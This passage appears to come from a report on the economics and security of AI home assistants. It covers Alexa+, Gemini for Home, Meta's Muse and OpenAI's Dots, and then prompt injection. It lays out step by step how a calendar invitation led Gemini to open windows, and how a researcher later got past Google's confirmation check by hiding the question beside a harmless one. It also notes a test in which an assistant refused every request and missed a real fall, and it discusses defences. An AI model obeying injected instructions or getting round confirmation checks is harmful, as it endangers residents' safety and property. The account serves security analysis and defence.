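European law will soon govern how companies secure household assistants, but it leaves them largely free to decide how much the assistants do on their own. Companies make that decision mainly on commercial grounds. Between early 2025 and late 2026, Amazon, Google, Meta and OpenAI released assistants that can run errands or operate a home. These assistants are expensive to run, and it isn't yet clear who will pay for them.

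### The argument that agents beat tools

In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016), the essayist Gwern Branwen argued that AI systems that act will outcompete those that only advise. Branwen was answering Holden Karnofsky, who had proposed advice-only "tool" AI as a safer design. In Karnofsky's account, a tool and an agent both work out which action would best achieve some aim, but the tool only displays that action, while the agent carries it out. A company can therefore turn a tool into an agent by adding the single step of carrying out the action.

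Branwen's economic argument relies on Amdahl's law, a rule from computing that speeding up one step of a process can never save more time than that step takes. If a person accounts for half the delay in a share-trading system, even infinitely fast software can only double the system's speed. The better the software gets, the more a company gains by removing the person. People may also stop adding anything useful. In chess matches where humans and computers played together as teams, Branwen writes, human judgement at first helped the computers, but by about 2007 human mistakes, including misclicks, increasingly decided games.

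Amdahl's law gives very different answers for different household jobs, as these invented timings show.

| Job | Time the machine or software takes | Time the person takes | Time saved by removing the person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing a washing cycle and running it | 90 minutes | 20 seconds | Less than 1% |
| Finding and booking a repairer with a search engine | 1 minute | 30 minutes | 97% |
| Approving a booking that an agent has prepared | 5 minutes | 10 seconds | 3% |

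On these figures, an agent is worth much more for shopping and paperwork than for running a washing machine. A confirmation prompt adds almost no delay if the owner answers at once. But if the owner doesn't see it for three hours, nearly all of the time the task takes is spent waiting for approval, and the repairer may have given the appointment to somebody else.

Branwen also expects agents to become more intelligent than tools, because an agent can choose what information to gather and learn from the results of its actions. An assistant that books a plumber may find out whether the plumber turned up, while one that only lists plumbers may not. Learning from results in this way favours companies with many users.

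The argument is weaker for homes. Branwen's clearest examples are traders and armies, who lose to faster rivals, but a family that orders its own detergent loses nothing to neighbours whose speaker orders theirs. The competition is between sellers, so the pressure depends on whether customers want agents or companies can profit from them anyway. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, an online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, asserts that AI companies build agents because users want them and it makes business sense. Branwen allows that regulation and fear of rare disasters may slow adoption, but expects people to prefer agents "unless they're considerably worse".

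### How Amazon lost money on Alexa

Amazon introduced the Echo, a speaker with the voice assistant Alexa, in 2014. It sold Echo devices cheaply and hoped owners would use them to shop, but many used them mainly for music, timers and the weather. The Information reported in 2018 that only about 2% of people with Alexa devices had bought anything by voice that year. According to internal documents seen by The Wall Street Journal in 2024, Amazon's devices business, which also sells Kindle e-readers, lost more than $25 billion between 2017 and 2021.

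The true loss is hard to calculate because Amazon's managers credited each device with part of what its owner later spent elsewhere at Amazon, and some owners would have spent that money anyway. Amazon can also afford to wait, since it made an operating profit of $28.1 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone (Amazon, 2026).

Every request also used Amazon's servers, so heavier use raised Amazon's costs even when it led to no sales. A language model makes each request more expensive, but it also lets the assistant do things that could bring in money, such as booking a restaurant or finding a raincoat.

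### Alexa+ and the switch to it

Amazon announced Alexa+ in February 2025 at $19.99 a month, with no extra charge for members of Prime, its paid delivery and video service. Prime then cost $14.99 a month in the United States, so hardly anybody had a reason to buy Alexa+ alone. Amazon has used the same structure in Japan, where it launched the assistant in October 2026. ケータイ Watch's *アマゾン「Alexa+」、提供開始 月額3000円でプライム会員は無料* (2026) reports that early access is free and that Alexa+ will then cost 3,000 yen a month, with no extra charge for Prime members.

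The price suggests Amazon expects to earn money from Alexa+ indirectly, by keeping people in Prime and getting them to buy more. It also means Amazon cannot learn much about demand from subscriptions, since most users never decide to pay for the assistant.

Many existing Echo devices could run Alexa+ because most of the processing happens on Amazon's servers. In early 2026, Amazon began switching Prime members' devices over automatically, and owners who preferred the old Alexa had to ask for it back. A family that had bought a speaker to play music could therefore end up with one that could also arrange repairs. In March 2025, Amazon had also removed a privacy setting that let owners of a few Echo models stop their devices from sending voice recordings to its servers. Amazon said its new AI features needed the servers' processing power.

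By October 2026, Prime members could use Alexa+ on Echo devices and tablets, in an app and on the web, according to *Amazon Prime comes with an Alexa upgrade you should know about* (Hively, 2026). Amazon has kept adding to what Alexa+ can buy, and *Your Echo smart speaker can now book your holiday* (Wilmot, 2026) describes a partnership with the travel company eDreams ODIGEO. At the Japanese launch, a manager asked Alexa+ to recommend rainwear, told it to put the second item in the shopping basket and then requested a restaurant table for four.

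New hardware gives Alexa more information and more devices to control. In October 2026, Amazon (2026) introduced a $99.99 Echo Dot with a built-in hub that connects directly to lights, thermostats and door locks, and began selling a version of its Echo Studio speaker with a camera, for $249.99 instead of $219.99. Alexa can recognise a box of cereal that the owner holds up and help reorder it. Amazon also owns Bee, whose wearable device turns conversations into summaries and to-do lists. According to Amazon (2026), customers can connect Bee to Alexa+ or to its shop "for personalized shopping", and Bee deletes the audio after processing it.

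### What the user figures count

Amazon says that "hundreds of millions" of customers use "the new Alexa experiences" and that they talk to Alexa two to three times more than before. It does not give a separate figure for Alexa+ or say how many people have let it complete a purchase or booking.

More than 400 million customers used Alexa for Shopping, a separate assistant in Amazon's shop, in the 12 months to autumn 2026 (Constantin, 2026, *Alexa for Shopping hits 400m users after Amazon blocked Meta's Muse*). Many of them may not own an Echo. American customers who use the assistant spend 50% more per order than those who don't, but the assistant may not be the cause, since people may be more likely to ask for help when buying a television than when buying batteries.

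Figures from Japan give a better idea of what people do at home. *生成AI搭載の次世代パーソナルアシスタント「Alexa+」国内で提供開始！* (2026) reports an Amazon manager's statement at the launch event that customers there have had nearly 30 billion exchanges with Alexa in three years. In the past year, Alexa carried out more than 2.6 billion smart home actions, or about seven million a day. The manager's examples, turning on the air conditioning and switching off the lights, are single commands that the old Alexa could already handle. The figures therefore show that people like voice control, but not that they want an agent.

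### Google's subscriptions and Samsung's refrigerators

Google charged more directly for its assistant. In October 2025, it launched Gemini for Home, which replaces Google Assistant on speakers and displays people already own. Basic commands remained free. For $10 a month, a household could hold longer conversations with the assistant, have it build automatic routines from descriptions in ordinary words, and keep 30 days of recorded camera events. A $20 plan added written descriptions of the footage.

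Camera owners were already used to paying for stored video, so Google could sell AI features as part of a familiar subscription. Subscription income gives Google less need to earn a commission each time the assistant acts, but more reason to sell cameras and have the assistant interpret more of what they record.

Samsung makes most of its money on an appliance from the initial sale. Some of its Family Hub refrigerators have an internal camera that recognises food and a door screen that American owners can use to order groceries from the delivery company Instacart. It would be a small step further for the refrigerator to detect that the milk has run out and order more. Samsung has promised up to seven years of software updates for its recent connected appliances, much longer than most camera makers offer.

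In September 2025, Samsung announced a trial of advertisements on the screens of Family Hub refrigerators in the United States, some of which had cost more than $2,000. The advertisements arrived in a software update. Owners who install updates for security fixes can therefore also receive features that serve the maker.

### Muse and Dots compete for the same job

A household assistant doesn't need a smart speaker. In September 2026, Meta launched Muse, a personal agent that "proactively helps people meet their goals" (Meta, *Introducing Muse*, 2026). According to Constantin's *Meta launches Muse, a personal AI agent* (2026), it can book, buy and negotiate for its user. CNA's *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy* (2026) reports that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada set up accounts in a month and a half. Meta planned to bring Muse to its smart glasses in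 November.

OpenAI announced its rival, Dots, three weeks after Muse (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI unveils 'dots' to rival to Meta's Muse*). Dots work inside ChatGPT and can browse the web, send emails and buy things, depending on which accounts the user connects. OpenAI first limited them to customers paying at least $100 a month, then opened them to those on its $20 plan on 2 December (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse*). OpenAI is also developing consumer devices with the former Apple designer Jony Ive.

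Amazon has good reason to worry about these agents. If Muse buys a family's detergent, Meta learns what the family wants and can choose the shop. Amazon also sells ads in its shop, and customers who send an agent may never see them. Amazon blocked Muse from its site in September 2026. Its chief executive, Andy Jassy, said the following month that few customers shop through outside agents because the experience is "still not great, nor more convenient" than going directly to a retailer. He expected Alexa for Shopping to become the main agent on Amazon.

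Jassy has an obvious interest in saying so, but Meta's figures are compatible with his claim. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said in the *Third Quarter 2026 Results Conference Call* (2026) that more than a quarter of people using Muse shop with it and that their average purchase is over $200. If that share applied to all 10 million accounts, a little over 2.5 million people would have shopped with Muse, less than 1% of the number who used Alexa for Shopping. About 25% of people who have set up Muse use it on a given day, which is high for a new app but still means that most do not.

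### Who pays for the errands

Unlike a cheap camera, an agent costs its maker money every time it works. Each Dot has its own cloud computer, according to *Musk says Grok Bot's costs are 'unsustainably high'* (Forlini, 2026), and OpenAI is developing a "background mode" in which a Dot would run for much of the day. Musk called the costs of Grok Bot, SpaceX's personal assistant, "unsustainably high" and suggested that SpaceX was cutting the computing power available to each user. Grok Bot had reached 800,000 paid weekly users by November 2026, according to *Grok Bot is growing fast* (Osmonbekov, 2026).

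Companies are trying several ways of covering these costs.

| Product | What the user pays | Other ways the company can earn money |
|---|---|---|
| Alexa+ | Included in Prime, or a separate monthly fee | More purchases in Amazon's shop, deals with partners, advertising |
| Gemini for Home | Basic use free, with paid plans for more features | Sales of cameras and speakers |
| Family Hub refrigerator | The price of the appliance | Advertising, grocery partnerships |
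| Dots | A ChatGPT plan costing at least $20 a month | Few needed if subscriptions cover the cost |
| Muse | Free for most people | Fees from businesses, subscriptions for heavy use, better-targeted advertising if users agree |

Meta wants businesses to pay a fee when Muse helps them complete a sale, a plan also described in Osmonbekov's *Mark Zuckerberg says over 10 million people used Meta's Muse* (2026). Zuckerberg said Meta's existing apps earn several hundred dollars a year from the average American user, and he expects Muse to earn more. If the fee were 2%, a figure invented for illustration, Meta would receive $4 from a $200 purchase and would need 75 such purchases a year to earn $300 from one person. Other income could make up part of the total, but a company with this goal has a strong incentive to get its agent to buy things often.

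It also has an incentive to favour shops that pay. An owner who asks for a good plumber usually cannot check how the agent chose one, which is the same kind of information asymmetry as in the camera market. The agent might leave out a better plumber because he paid no commission, without the owner knowing. No evidence suggests that Muse or Alexa+ does this, but the incentive will last as long as businesses pay for an agent that is supposed to work for their customers.

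### Why the maker stays in touch

Agents cost money to run, so their makers need to keep earning from them and have more to lose from poor security. XiongMai had little to lose when attackers hijacked its recorders, because the owners had already paid and seldom noticed. If someone tricks Alexa+ into spending an owner's money, the owner will probably notice and may cancel Prime. Amazon also has the account details to warn owners, and it can fix the part of the assistant that runs on its servers without waiting for anyone to install an update. It guarantees security updates for its devices for at least four years after it stops selling them as new.

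A camera abandoned by its maker can keep working for years with the same flaws, but an assistant that depends on its maker's servers can stop working when they close. The AI Pin, a $699 wearable assistant from the start-up Humane, stopped working almost entirely in February 2025, when Humane sold most of its assets to HP and closed the servers. Buyers lost their money, but the pins did not stay online as easy targets for attackers.

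A maker that stays in touch may still not be careful about what its agent is allowed to do. Suppose an assistant costs $5 per household each month to run, and its maker earns 3% of each purchase, or $1.50 on an average purchase of $50. Suppose too that some owners lose interest when asked to confirm, and that an assistant finds more things to buy if it can read email.

| Each month, per household | Confirms every purchase | Rarely asks | Rarely asks and reads email |
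|---|---|---|---|
| Purchases | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Commission | $4.50 | $6.00 | $7.50 |
| Running cost | $5.00 | $5.00 | $5.00 |
| Result | 50 cents lost | $1.00 earned | $2.50 earned |

Assistants that have the most access and ask the fewest questions do best commercially, while cautious ones lose money. Real agents already ask for a lot of access. *OpenAI Dot vs. Meta Muse* (Parvez, 2026) reports that Muse and Dot can both use emails, logins and calendars. They need much of this to be useful, since an assistant can't plan around a dentist's appointment it doesn't know about. But anyone who took control of the agent could use the same access.

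Mistakes give the maker a reason to keep confirmations if it has to pay for them. In the example, dropping most confirmations earns the maker an extra $1.50 a month. If each unwanted purchase cost it $10 in refunds and handling, one additional mistake every six or seven months would cancel the gain. If the customer bore the loss, the maker could tolerate many more mistakes. The EU's new liability directive does not make companies pay for money that an assistant wastes, so customers may often bear losses that the shop's ordinary returns policy doesn't cover.

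Subscriptions create a milder version of the problem. A company that charges $20 a month loses money on its heaviest users, so it has no direct reason to encourage unnecessary purchases. But it still competes on convenience, and a reviewer may mark down an assistant that keeps asking questions. It can also save money by giving routine tasks to smaller models, as OpenAI began doing with Dots in November 2026. That is sensible for unsubscribing from a mailing list, but a smaller model may be easier to fool. Researchers have already used a calendar invitation to make Google's Gemini operate devices in a home.

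Meta has taken some steps that go against its incentive to collect as much data as possible. Each Muse user has a separate virtual machine, a simulated computer that keeps their data apart from other users'. Meta promised at launch to keep Muse conversations separate from its advertising business, and its later plan lets users choose to connect the two. It is also working on a version whose contents even Meta could not see. If most users leave the advertising connection off, Meta will have to rely more on fees from sales.

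### What happens when agents become cheap

The ongoing cost to makers of running the AI in their products is falling fast. Forlini reports that GPT-6.2 Sol, which OpenAI released in November 2026, costs about one-seventh as much as GPT-6 Astra on the harder everyday tasks in OpenAI's own test, which include ordering groceries and booking classes. Meta expects to make Muse more than ten times as cost-efficient within a year. The research group Epoch AI estimates in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026) that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold a year.

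At that rate, a maker that launched the invented assistant two years later would pay about 36 cents to run it for the first year, instead of $60, and less than 40 cents for five years in total. It could add that amount to the price of the speaker and never charge a subscription or earn a commission.

This would remove much of the pressure on an honest company to make the agent buy things, but a careless company could go back to the business model of the cheap camera.

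Costs may not fall that far in practice. Epoch AI's estimate applies to a fixed level of ability, whereas companies tend to use the savings to offer better models that work for longer. Forlini points out that agents use more computing power as they become more capable and run more of the time. Even so, the maker of an unbranded speaker doesn't need the best model, only one good enough to advertise the speaker as an "AI agent" on the box.

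Small models that run on the device itself would end its dependence on remote servers. The AI chip in the new Echo Dot currently only helps the speaker tell when somebody is talking to it and filter out noise. The small model that Saxton tested was fast but made basic mistakes. Once such models are reliable enough to sell, a factory could copy a free one onto a cheap chip and ship the device without running any servers.

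Such a device could keep conversations in the house, and it would keep working if the maker went bankrupt. A laboratory could test a fixed model once and know that every unit contained the same one. But if somebody found a sentence that made the model unlock doors, that sentence would keep working on every unit for as long as the units were in use. The maker would have no monthly income from those units to lose and perhaps no way to send them a repair.

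A speaker without a company behind it would probably have more trouble making purchases, because payment firms and retailers can refuse to deal with it, as Amazon did with Muse. They can't stop it from controlling locks, heaters and ovens on the home network. The cheapest agents may therefore be better at operating a home than at spending money. The EU's rule on support would require makers to maintain them for five years, but the authorities could enforce it only if they could find the seller.

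### Whether buyers want any of this

Surveys and experiments are less encouraging for companies than the companies' own announcements. In a 2024 paper in the *Journal of Hospitality Marketing & Management*, Cicek, Gursoy and Lu showed people product descriptions that differed only in whether they mentioned artificial intelligence. People who saw the term were less willing to buy, partly because they trusted the product less. The effect was stronger for products where a failure could be costly or dangerous, which is discouraging for companies selling locks that an assistant controls. However, the experiments measured reactions to a label, and people who dislike the words "artificial intelligence" may still enjoy a speaker that understands them.

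Some companies have changed course. At a trade show in January 2026, Dell's head of product said that consumers were not buying computers because of AI, and that AI probably confused them. Dell kept putting AI chips in its laptops but talked about them less. Humane fared worse because it had no other product.

Unreliable software has delayed larger companies. Amazon demonstrated a new Alexa based on a language model in September 2023 but did not release Alexa+ until 2025. The Washington Post reported that wrong answers in testing had contributed to a late postponement. Apple advertised that its assistant Siri would be able to act across apps, then announced in March 2025 that the feature would take longer than planned. Apple executives later said the first version had not been reliable enough. Both companies accepted bad publicity over the delay rather than release an assistant that made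 mistakes in millions of homes.

However, millions of people set up Muse within weeks, and hundreds of thousands pay to use Grok Bot. Many early users of any new technology are enthusiasts, though, and most people do not pay for Muse. Sales of Amazon's two Echo Studio speakers would be a more useful guide to demand, but Amazon has not published them. The version with a camera costs $30 more, so its share of sales would show roughly how many buyers value what the assistant can do with a camera, although some would want it only to check on the house.

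Weak demand may limit what companies can charge for agents more than it limits how many homes have them. Alexa+ could appear on Prime members' speakers without their wanting it, and a shopper who chooses a refrigerator for its shelves may get an assistant with it. Owners who are indifferent to the assistant are also unlikely to review its permissions or switch features off, so the maker's default settings will usually stay in place.

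## Attacks on AI agents that control homes

An assistant that runs a home takes requests from its owner, but it also reads emails, calendar entries and messages, some of them from strangers. In a prompt injection attack, attackers hide instructions for the assistant in this material.

Ordinary software keeps commands separate from data, so a calendar app can display an event called "Delete everything" without deleting anything. A language model receives the maker's rules, the owner's request and the event title as a single block of text, and has to infer from the wording which parts to act on. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026), a security analysis of add-ons for AI agents, contrasts older software attacks, which exploit a program's failure to separate commands from data, with attacks on agent add-ons, for which nobody has defined such a separation.

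*A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) points out that an attacker only needs to place malicious text somewhere the agent will look, such as a web page, an email or a shared document. The attacker doesn't have to talk to the agent or touch the device. A router that would have kept Mirai out doesn't stop this attack, because the agent fetches the text itself.

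### The calendar invitation

In February 2025, the researchers Nassi, Cohen and Yair told Google that they had used calendar invitations to operate devices in a home through its Gemini assistant. They carried out the attacks on their own accounts and describe them in *Invitation Is All You Need!* (2025).

Gemini used a central model, the orchestrator, to plan each request and hand parts of it to specialised agents, including one for the calendar and one for home devices. Google had taken some precautions. Only the orchestrator could start an agent, and each agent kept its working text to itself. But the orchestrator still had to read each agent's answer, and the attack used that opening:

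1. The attacker sends the owner a calendar invitation with an instruction in its title.
2. The owner asks Gemini about the week's events.
3. The calendar agent fetches the events and passes their titles to the orchestrator.
4. The orchestrator treats the malicious title as an instruction to do something later, when the owner next makes an ordinary reply such as "thanks".
5. The owner thanks Gemini, and the orchestrator tells the home agent to open the windows.

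The delay got around a safeguard that stopped text in one agent's material from immediately starting another agent. In other runs, the researchers turned on a boiler and the lights.

The attacker needed a laptop and the owner's email address. The owner's settings determine whether a stranger's invitation appears in the calendar automatically, and the researchers expected most people to have kept the default, which allows it. A former friend or a spouse might get through a stricter setting, because Google would already count them as known senders.

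The paper lists 14 scenarios. Besides controlling household devices, they include deleting appointments, starting a video call that filmed the user, and sending email subject lines to an outside server. The researchers relied on someone else's earlier demonstration for one scenario and only outlined the last, a worm that would spread by email.

### Why an open window counted as "minor"

Nassi and colleagues rated the risks with a method adapted from the car industry. They scored each attack from zero (hard) to three (easy) on six factors, such as equipment, expertise and preparation time. Most attacks averaged 2.5, just above the 2.4 needed for a rating of "very likely". They then rated the harm in four ways and used the worst rating.

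| Type of harm | Opening the windows | Turning on the boiler or lights |
|---|---|---|
| Operational | Minor | Minor |
| Financial | Negligible | Minor |
| Safety | Severe | Moderate |
| Privacy | Critical | Negligible |
| Overall risk | Critical | High |

The operational rating measures how hard it is to undo the action. An owner can easily close a window or switch off a light, so the researchers rated the operational harm as minor. Opening the windows was still a critical risk overall because somebody could photograph the resident through them and a burglar could climb in.

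The action is easy to undo only if somebody notices it. Nassi and colleagues allow for this in the financial rating, since a boiler could run for hours or days while its owner is away. A burglar needs the window open for only a few minutes, so the owner may close it too late to prevent a burglary.

The paper classes 73% of the threats as high risk or worse, although its list has ten out of 14, which is 71%. The score behind "very likely" measures how easily someone could carry out the attack, not how often anyone does. Engadget's *Researchers hacked Google Gemini to take control of a smart home* describes such attacks as "exceedingly rare".

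### Google's repairs and the next attack

Google asked for 90 days to respond. It then tightened its checks on links, improved the classifier that looks for malicious instructions in incoming text, and required confirmation for more of the risky actions, including device control. It reran the original attacks, with variations, to check that the defences worked. In its statement, Google called the attack techniques "theoretical", though the researchers had filmed them working.

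Nassi and colleagues estimated that a similar set of defences would cut the ease score from 2.5 to about 1.17, just within the "unlikely" range, which ends at 1.2. They assumed that an attacker facing these defences would need expertise in AI, a cluster of graphics processors and months of preparation.

One of the three, Or Yair of the security company SafeBreach, got past Google's defences much sooner than that. He reported a new attack on 17 August 2025, less than two months after Google's statement. SafeBreach's *Gemini’s Secret Affair* (2026) explains that the attack started with a phone notification, so an attacker could use WhatsApp, Slack or a text message.

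Google's new check blocked Yair's old method every time. By trial and error, he worked out that it probably compared the user's last reply with the assistant's last question, so a bare "yes" could open a window only if Gemini had just asked about opening one. He then made Gemini ask about the window in a form the user would not notice or understand, together with a harmless question. When the user said yes to the harmless question, the check accepted the answer as permission to open the window.

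Yair could again operate the windows, boiler and lights. He also planted false information in Gemini's long-term memory and scheduled a daily task, which no attack in the first study had achieved.

Google confirmed on 14 November 2025 that an improved classifier stopped these attacks. The repair took three months, which is reasonable. TechRepublic's *Malicious WhatsApp, Slack Alerts Could Have Exposed Millions of Android Users* reports that Google made the change on its servers and that the researchers found no evidence that criminals had used the flaw.

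The classifier may still miss the next variation of the attack. SafeBreach argues that existing defences are inadequate as long as a single model handles both the system's instructions and the conversation, because an attacker only has to look legitimate enough. SafeBreach sells security products, so it has a commercial interest in this argument, but the sequence of events supports it.

### How often attacks succeed

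The best figures come from a public competition run with AI companies and the British and American governments' AI institutes. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to attack 13 models, in settings that included home automation. To succeed, an attacker usually had to make the agent do something harmful and keep any sign of it out of the agent's final reply.

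Attackers succeeded against every model tested, with success rates ranging from 0.5% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. More capable models were only slightly more resistant. Some attacks worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on models from several companies.

Attackers in the competition had the advantage of reading the preceding conversation and knowing exactly which action to trigger, so Dziemian and colleagues regard the rates as an upper limit for attacks with a single attempt. The models date from 2025, and most ran with their reasoning mode switched off, so current products may resist attacks better.

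Even a low success rate offers limited protection against an attacker who keeps trying. Suppose an attacker sends one household 20 different messages, each with an independent chance of working. The chance that at least one works is about 10% if the success rate is 0.5% per message, and about 83% if it is 8.5%. The family might notice 20 strange messages, but the assistant will read them even if the family doesn't.

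### Sounds, screens and a real fall

A microphone picks up everyone in the room, so an attacker can also use sound. In *Piggybacking on Perception*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) tested commands that overlap with the user's speech and are hard for people to hear or understand. They made 2,160 recordings for eight kinds of situation, including smart home control, and played them to 11 AI agents. The attacks worked against Gemini 3 Pro 69.1% of the time on average.

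Liu and colleagues tested the attacks in a simulated environment that recorded which action the agent chose. They warn that a real product might not carry out that action, but they confirmed some of the attacks on a commercial phone, the Doubao AI Smartphone.

The researchers also built a defence that separates overlapping sounds and checks whether the command comes from the same speaker as the rest of the request. It detected up to 96% of attacks but raised more false alarms when several people were talking, which is normal in a family kitchen.

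Many misleading signals in a home are accidental. For *PromptShield Home*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) filmed short scenes in which a system had to act, refuse or ask the user. In some, people talked to each other or a television character said something that sounded like a command. Doing nothing was correct in 14 of the 17 scored scenes, and acting was correct in the other three, including one in which somebody had really fallen.

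| System | Acted when it should not have (14 scenes) | Acted when it should have (3 scenes) |
|---|---|---|
| Simple detectors for wake words, poses and on-screen text | 14 | 3 |
| AI model that watches the video | 0 | 0 |
| Same model with a transcript of the speech | 4 | 0 |
| Two AI models, with a third choosing between them | 1 | 1 |

All nine AI set-ups missed the fall. The one with the highest accuracy, 82%, refused to act in every scene. A maker could therefore truthfully advertise that its assistant resists nearly all attacks even if it refuses nearly every request. Test results need to include how often an assistant obeys genuine requests as well as how often it resists false ones.

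This was a small pilot, with only three scenes in which a television or screen supplied the false command. Zhang and colleagues worked out what simple detectors would do instead of running them. A system that always picked the better of the detectors and the video model would get 16 of the 17 scenes right, but nobody has built one that can do this. The video model also needs about 60GB of graphics memory, too much to run constantly in a home.

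### Agents that households install themselves

Some owners build their own assistant by connecting a language model to Home Assistant, free software that controls devices from many makers. *Increasing Resilience of Smart Home Agents* (Terrazas and Cotilla-Sanchez, 2026) tested six models on controlling devices this way. Its score combines the share of required commands that a model issued with the share of the model's commands that were correct.

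The best model scored about 90% on 250 complicated requests involving several devices, but no model reached 50% on 25 problems such as power failures, lost connections and conflicting sensor readings. With only 25 problems, those lower scores are uncertain by up to about ten percentage points, and neither test included an attacker. Still, the low scores are a reason not to rely on the agent to notice and repair the damage after an attack.

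Terrazas and Cotilla-Sanchez gave the agent a fixed set of tools and a temporary access key that the owner could cancel at any time, and they kept it away from the operating system and network settings. When they told it to access those areas, it tried to get the information with the tools it had, but failed.

The researchers were less strict about the home itself. Home Assistant has a narrower interface for language models, which limits the model to devices the owner has chosen to expose. They rejected it because it excluded administrative tasks and they wanted the agent to have more autonomy. Their experiment had no critical devices, but a hobbyist might make the same choice in a house with a connected front door.

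Add-ons called "skills" bring a further risk. A skill is a set of instructions, sometimes with small programs, that teaches an agent a new task. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* cites an examination of 42,447 skills in which patterns associated with prompt injection were the most common type of vulnerability. It also cites researchers who redirected an agent with three lines of text. Even a skill written without malicious intent can cause trouble if it fetches a web page containing someone else's instructions. The figures cover skills in general, so they don't show how common the problem is among skills for the home.

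### Why a password-style rule would not work

Britain's ban on shared default passwords is a single rule, and an inspector can easily test whether a device complies. An equivalent rule for AI assistants might be that they must not follow instructions in the material they read.

That rule would forbid some actions owners want. An owner may well tell the assistant to follow a plumber's emailed instructions for shutting off a leaking water supply. The same instructions in an unexpected email could be an attack. An inspector would have to judge what the owner intended, which nobody can determine by examining the device.

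Attacks also take too many forms for a simple test. *The Devil is in the Context* (2026) sorts them by nine features, such as whether an instruction fits the topic of the owner's request and whether it waits for a particular condition. Each feature has two categories, which allows 512 combinations. Just six publicly documented attacks together cover both categories of every feature. One attack put its instruction in a single spreadsheet cell. Another looked like an ordinary bug report, which a filter that searches for off-topic commands could miss.

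| | Shared default password | Prompt injection |
|---|---|---|
| What the attacker needs | The password and a connection to the device | A way to get text, sound or an image to the assistant |
| Does the same attack work each time? | Yes, on every unit that still has the password | Not necessarily |
| How an inspector can test for it | Examine one unit | Try many attacks, without being sure of finding one that works |
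| Known complete repair | A different password for each unit | None |
| Repair after sale | Often impossible on cheap devices | Often possible on the company's servers |

Assistants have the advantage in the last row, at least while a company runs the servers. But repairs so far have dealt with particular attacks, and researchers keep finding others. Constantin (2026) reported in *AI agent security* in July that four teams had broken AI agents in four different ways within ten days, all through the same underlying flaw.

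### Three partial defences

Yair's attack shows that the most obvious protection, asking the owner before a risky action, depends on who words the question. Gemini asked for permission within the conversation, so an attacker who could influence the conversation could disguise the question. If ordinary software displayed "Open the bedroom window?" with a button in a separate app, the language model could not reword it.

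Even a well-designed confirmation prompt relies on the owner's attention. A person who approves 20 harmless requests a day will probably approve the twenty-first without reading it. Nassi and colleagues recommend a countdown with a cancel button as a last resort, but they left it out of their risk estimate because it relies on the user to stop the attack. They also recommend telling owners what the assistant has done and letting them reverse it. That would work well for a light, but it would help little if a burglar had already entered through a window the assistant opened.

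Narrow permissions limit the damage from an attack even if the owner doesn't notice it. Willison (2024), a software developer's blog, quoted a Google help page that said Gemini could not perform some actions on security devices "like gates, cameras, locks, doors, and garage doors". The examples did not include windows, and researchers got Gemini to open windows a few months later. A list of restricted devices can easily omit one that poses the same risk as the others.

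A broader rule, also proposed by Nassi and colleagues, would stop an assistant from starting another agent once it has read material from outside, unless the owner confirms. This would block the calendar attack however the attacker worded the title. The rule would have to apply for the rest of the conversation, because the attack waited for the owner's next reply. It would also make the assistant less convenient, since an owner who says "turn on the heating if my mother writes that she's coming" would have to approve the heating separately.

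The remaining approach is to separate trusted from untrusted text. Gemini partly did this by giving each agent its own working text, but event titles still reached the orchestrator. In a stricter design, the calendar agent could pass on only the date and time. No instructions could then get through, but Gemini could no longer tell the owner what the appointment was.

Nassi and colleagues suggest a less drastic check, in which the assistant runs a request twice, once with the outside material and once without it. If only the first run opens a window, the outside material must have caused it, and the assistant should ask the owner. Running everything twice would roughly double the computing cost, a serious drawback for companies that already struggle to pay for their agents.

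Makers can combine these measures, and a combination should be harder to beat. But Dziemian and colleagues warn that attackers who adapt to a defence have got past some defences that were originally reported to block every attack. This strengthens the case for fixed limits that the model cannot override, at least on the few actions that could let in a burglar or start a fire.

### What Matter secures

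Matter is a technical standard that lets household devices from different makers work together. Semiconductor Engineering's *Defending Smart Homes Against AI Cyber Attacks* recommends it as a defence against AI-assisted hacking. Under Matter, each device gets only the permissions it needs, so an attacker who takes over a light bulb can do little with it. The article also promotes the chip maker Infineon's products.

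That protection would help against something like Mirai, in which one insecure device becomes a way to reach others, but it does much less against prompt injection. A lock can check that a command comes from a controller the owner has authorised and that nobody has altered it on the way. In an attack like the one on Gemini, the command would pass both checks because it would come unaltered from the authorised assistant. The lock would have no information about the email that prompted the command.

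Matter's permissions still help if the owner uses them to deny the assistant access to the lock. But an owner who wants the assistant to let in a plumber has to grant that access, and the home's security then depends on the assistant's judgement about when to unlock the door.

### American standards for agents

The US government has started work on standards for AI agents but has set no binding rules for those in homes. In February 2026, NIST's *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation* set out three aims: to support industry-led standards, encourage open-source protocols for agents, and fund or conduct research on agent security and identity. NIST asked for comments on agent security by 9 March and on identity by 2 April.

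*Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026), published in October, is the second article in a NIST series on agent identity, meaning how an agent proves who it is and what it may do. The law firm Pillsbury notes that NIST's related project deals with business systems, and that NIST's frameworks are not binding but often influence regulators and government purchasing. Better identity checks could help a household cancel an agent's access or find out which agent opened a door. They would not have stopped the calendar attack, because Gemini was using its own identity and permissions.

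NIST has also begun to classify the attacks. On 9 November 2026, it published a draft of *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Hamin, 2026), which defines terms for attacks on AI systems and describes ways to reduce the harm. According to NIST (2026), the draft focuses on agents and is open for comment until 18 December. NIST intends it as a common vocabulary for later standards. It could help a testing laboratory decide which kinds of attack to try, but not how many an assistant must resist to pass.

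In October 2026, NIST, NSA and CISA published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training*, which recommends ten voluntary practices, such as monitoring agents and keeping evidence. "Super intelligence" is the government's new term for AI. The document is mainly for organisations that train or test very capable agents. Its definition of a "control incident" excludes actions that an outside attacker directed, so it would not cover an agent that opened a window because of a malicious invitation.

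## Robot vacuum cleaners, home humanoids and AI toys

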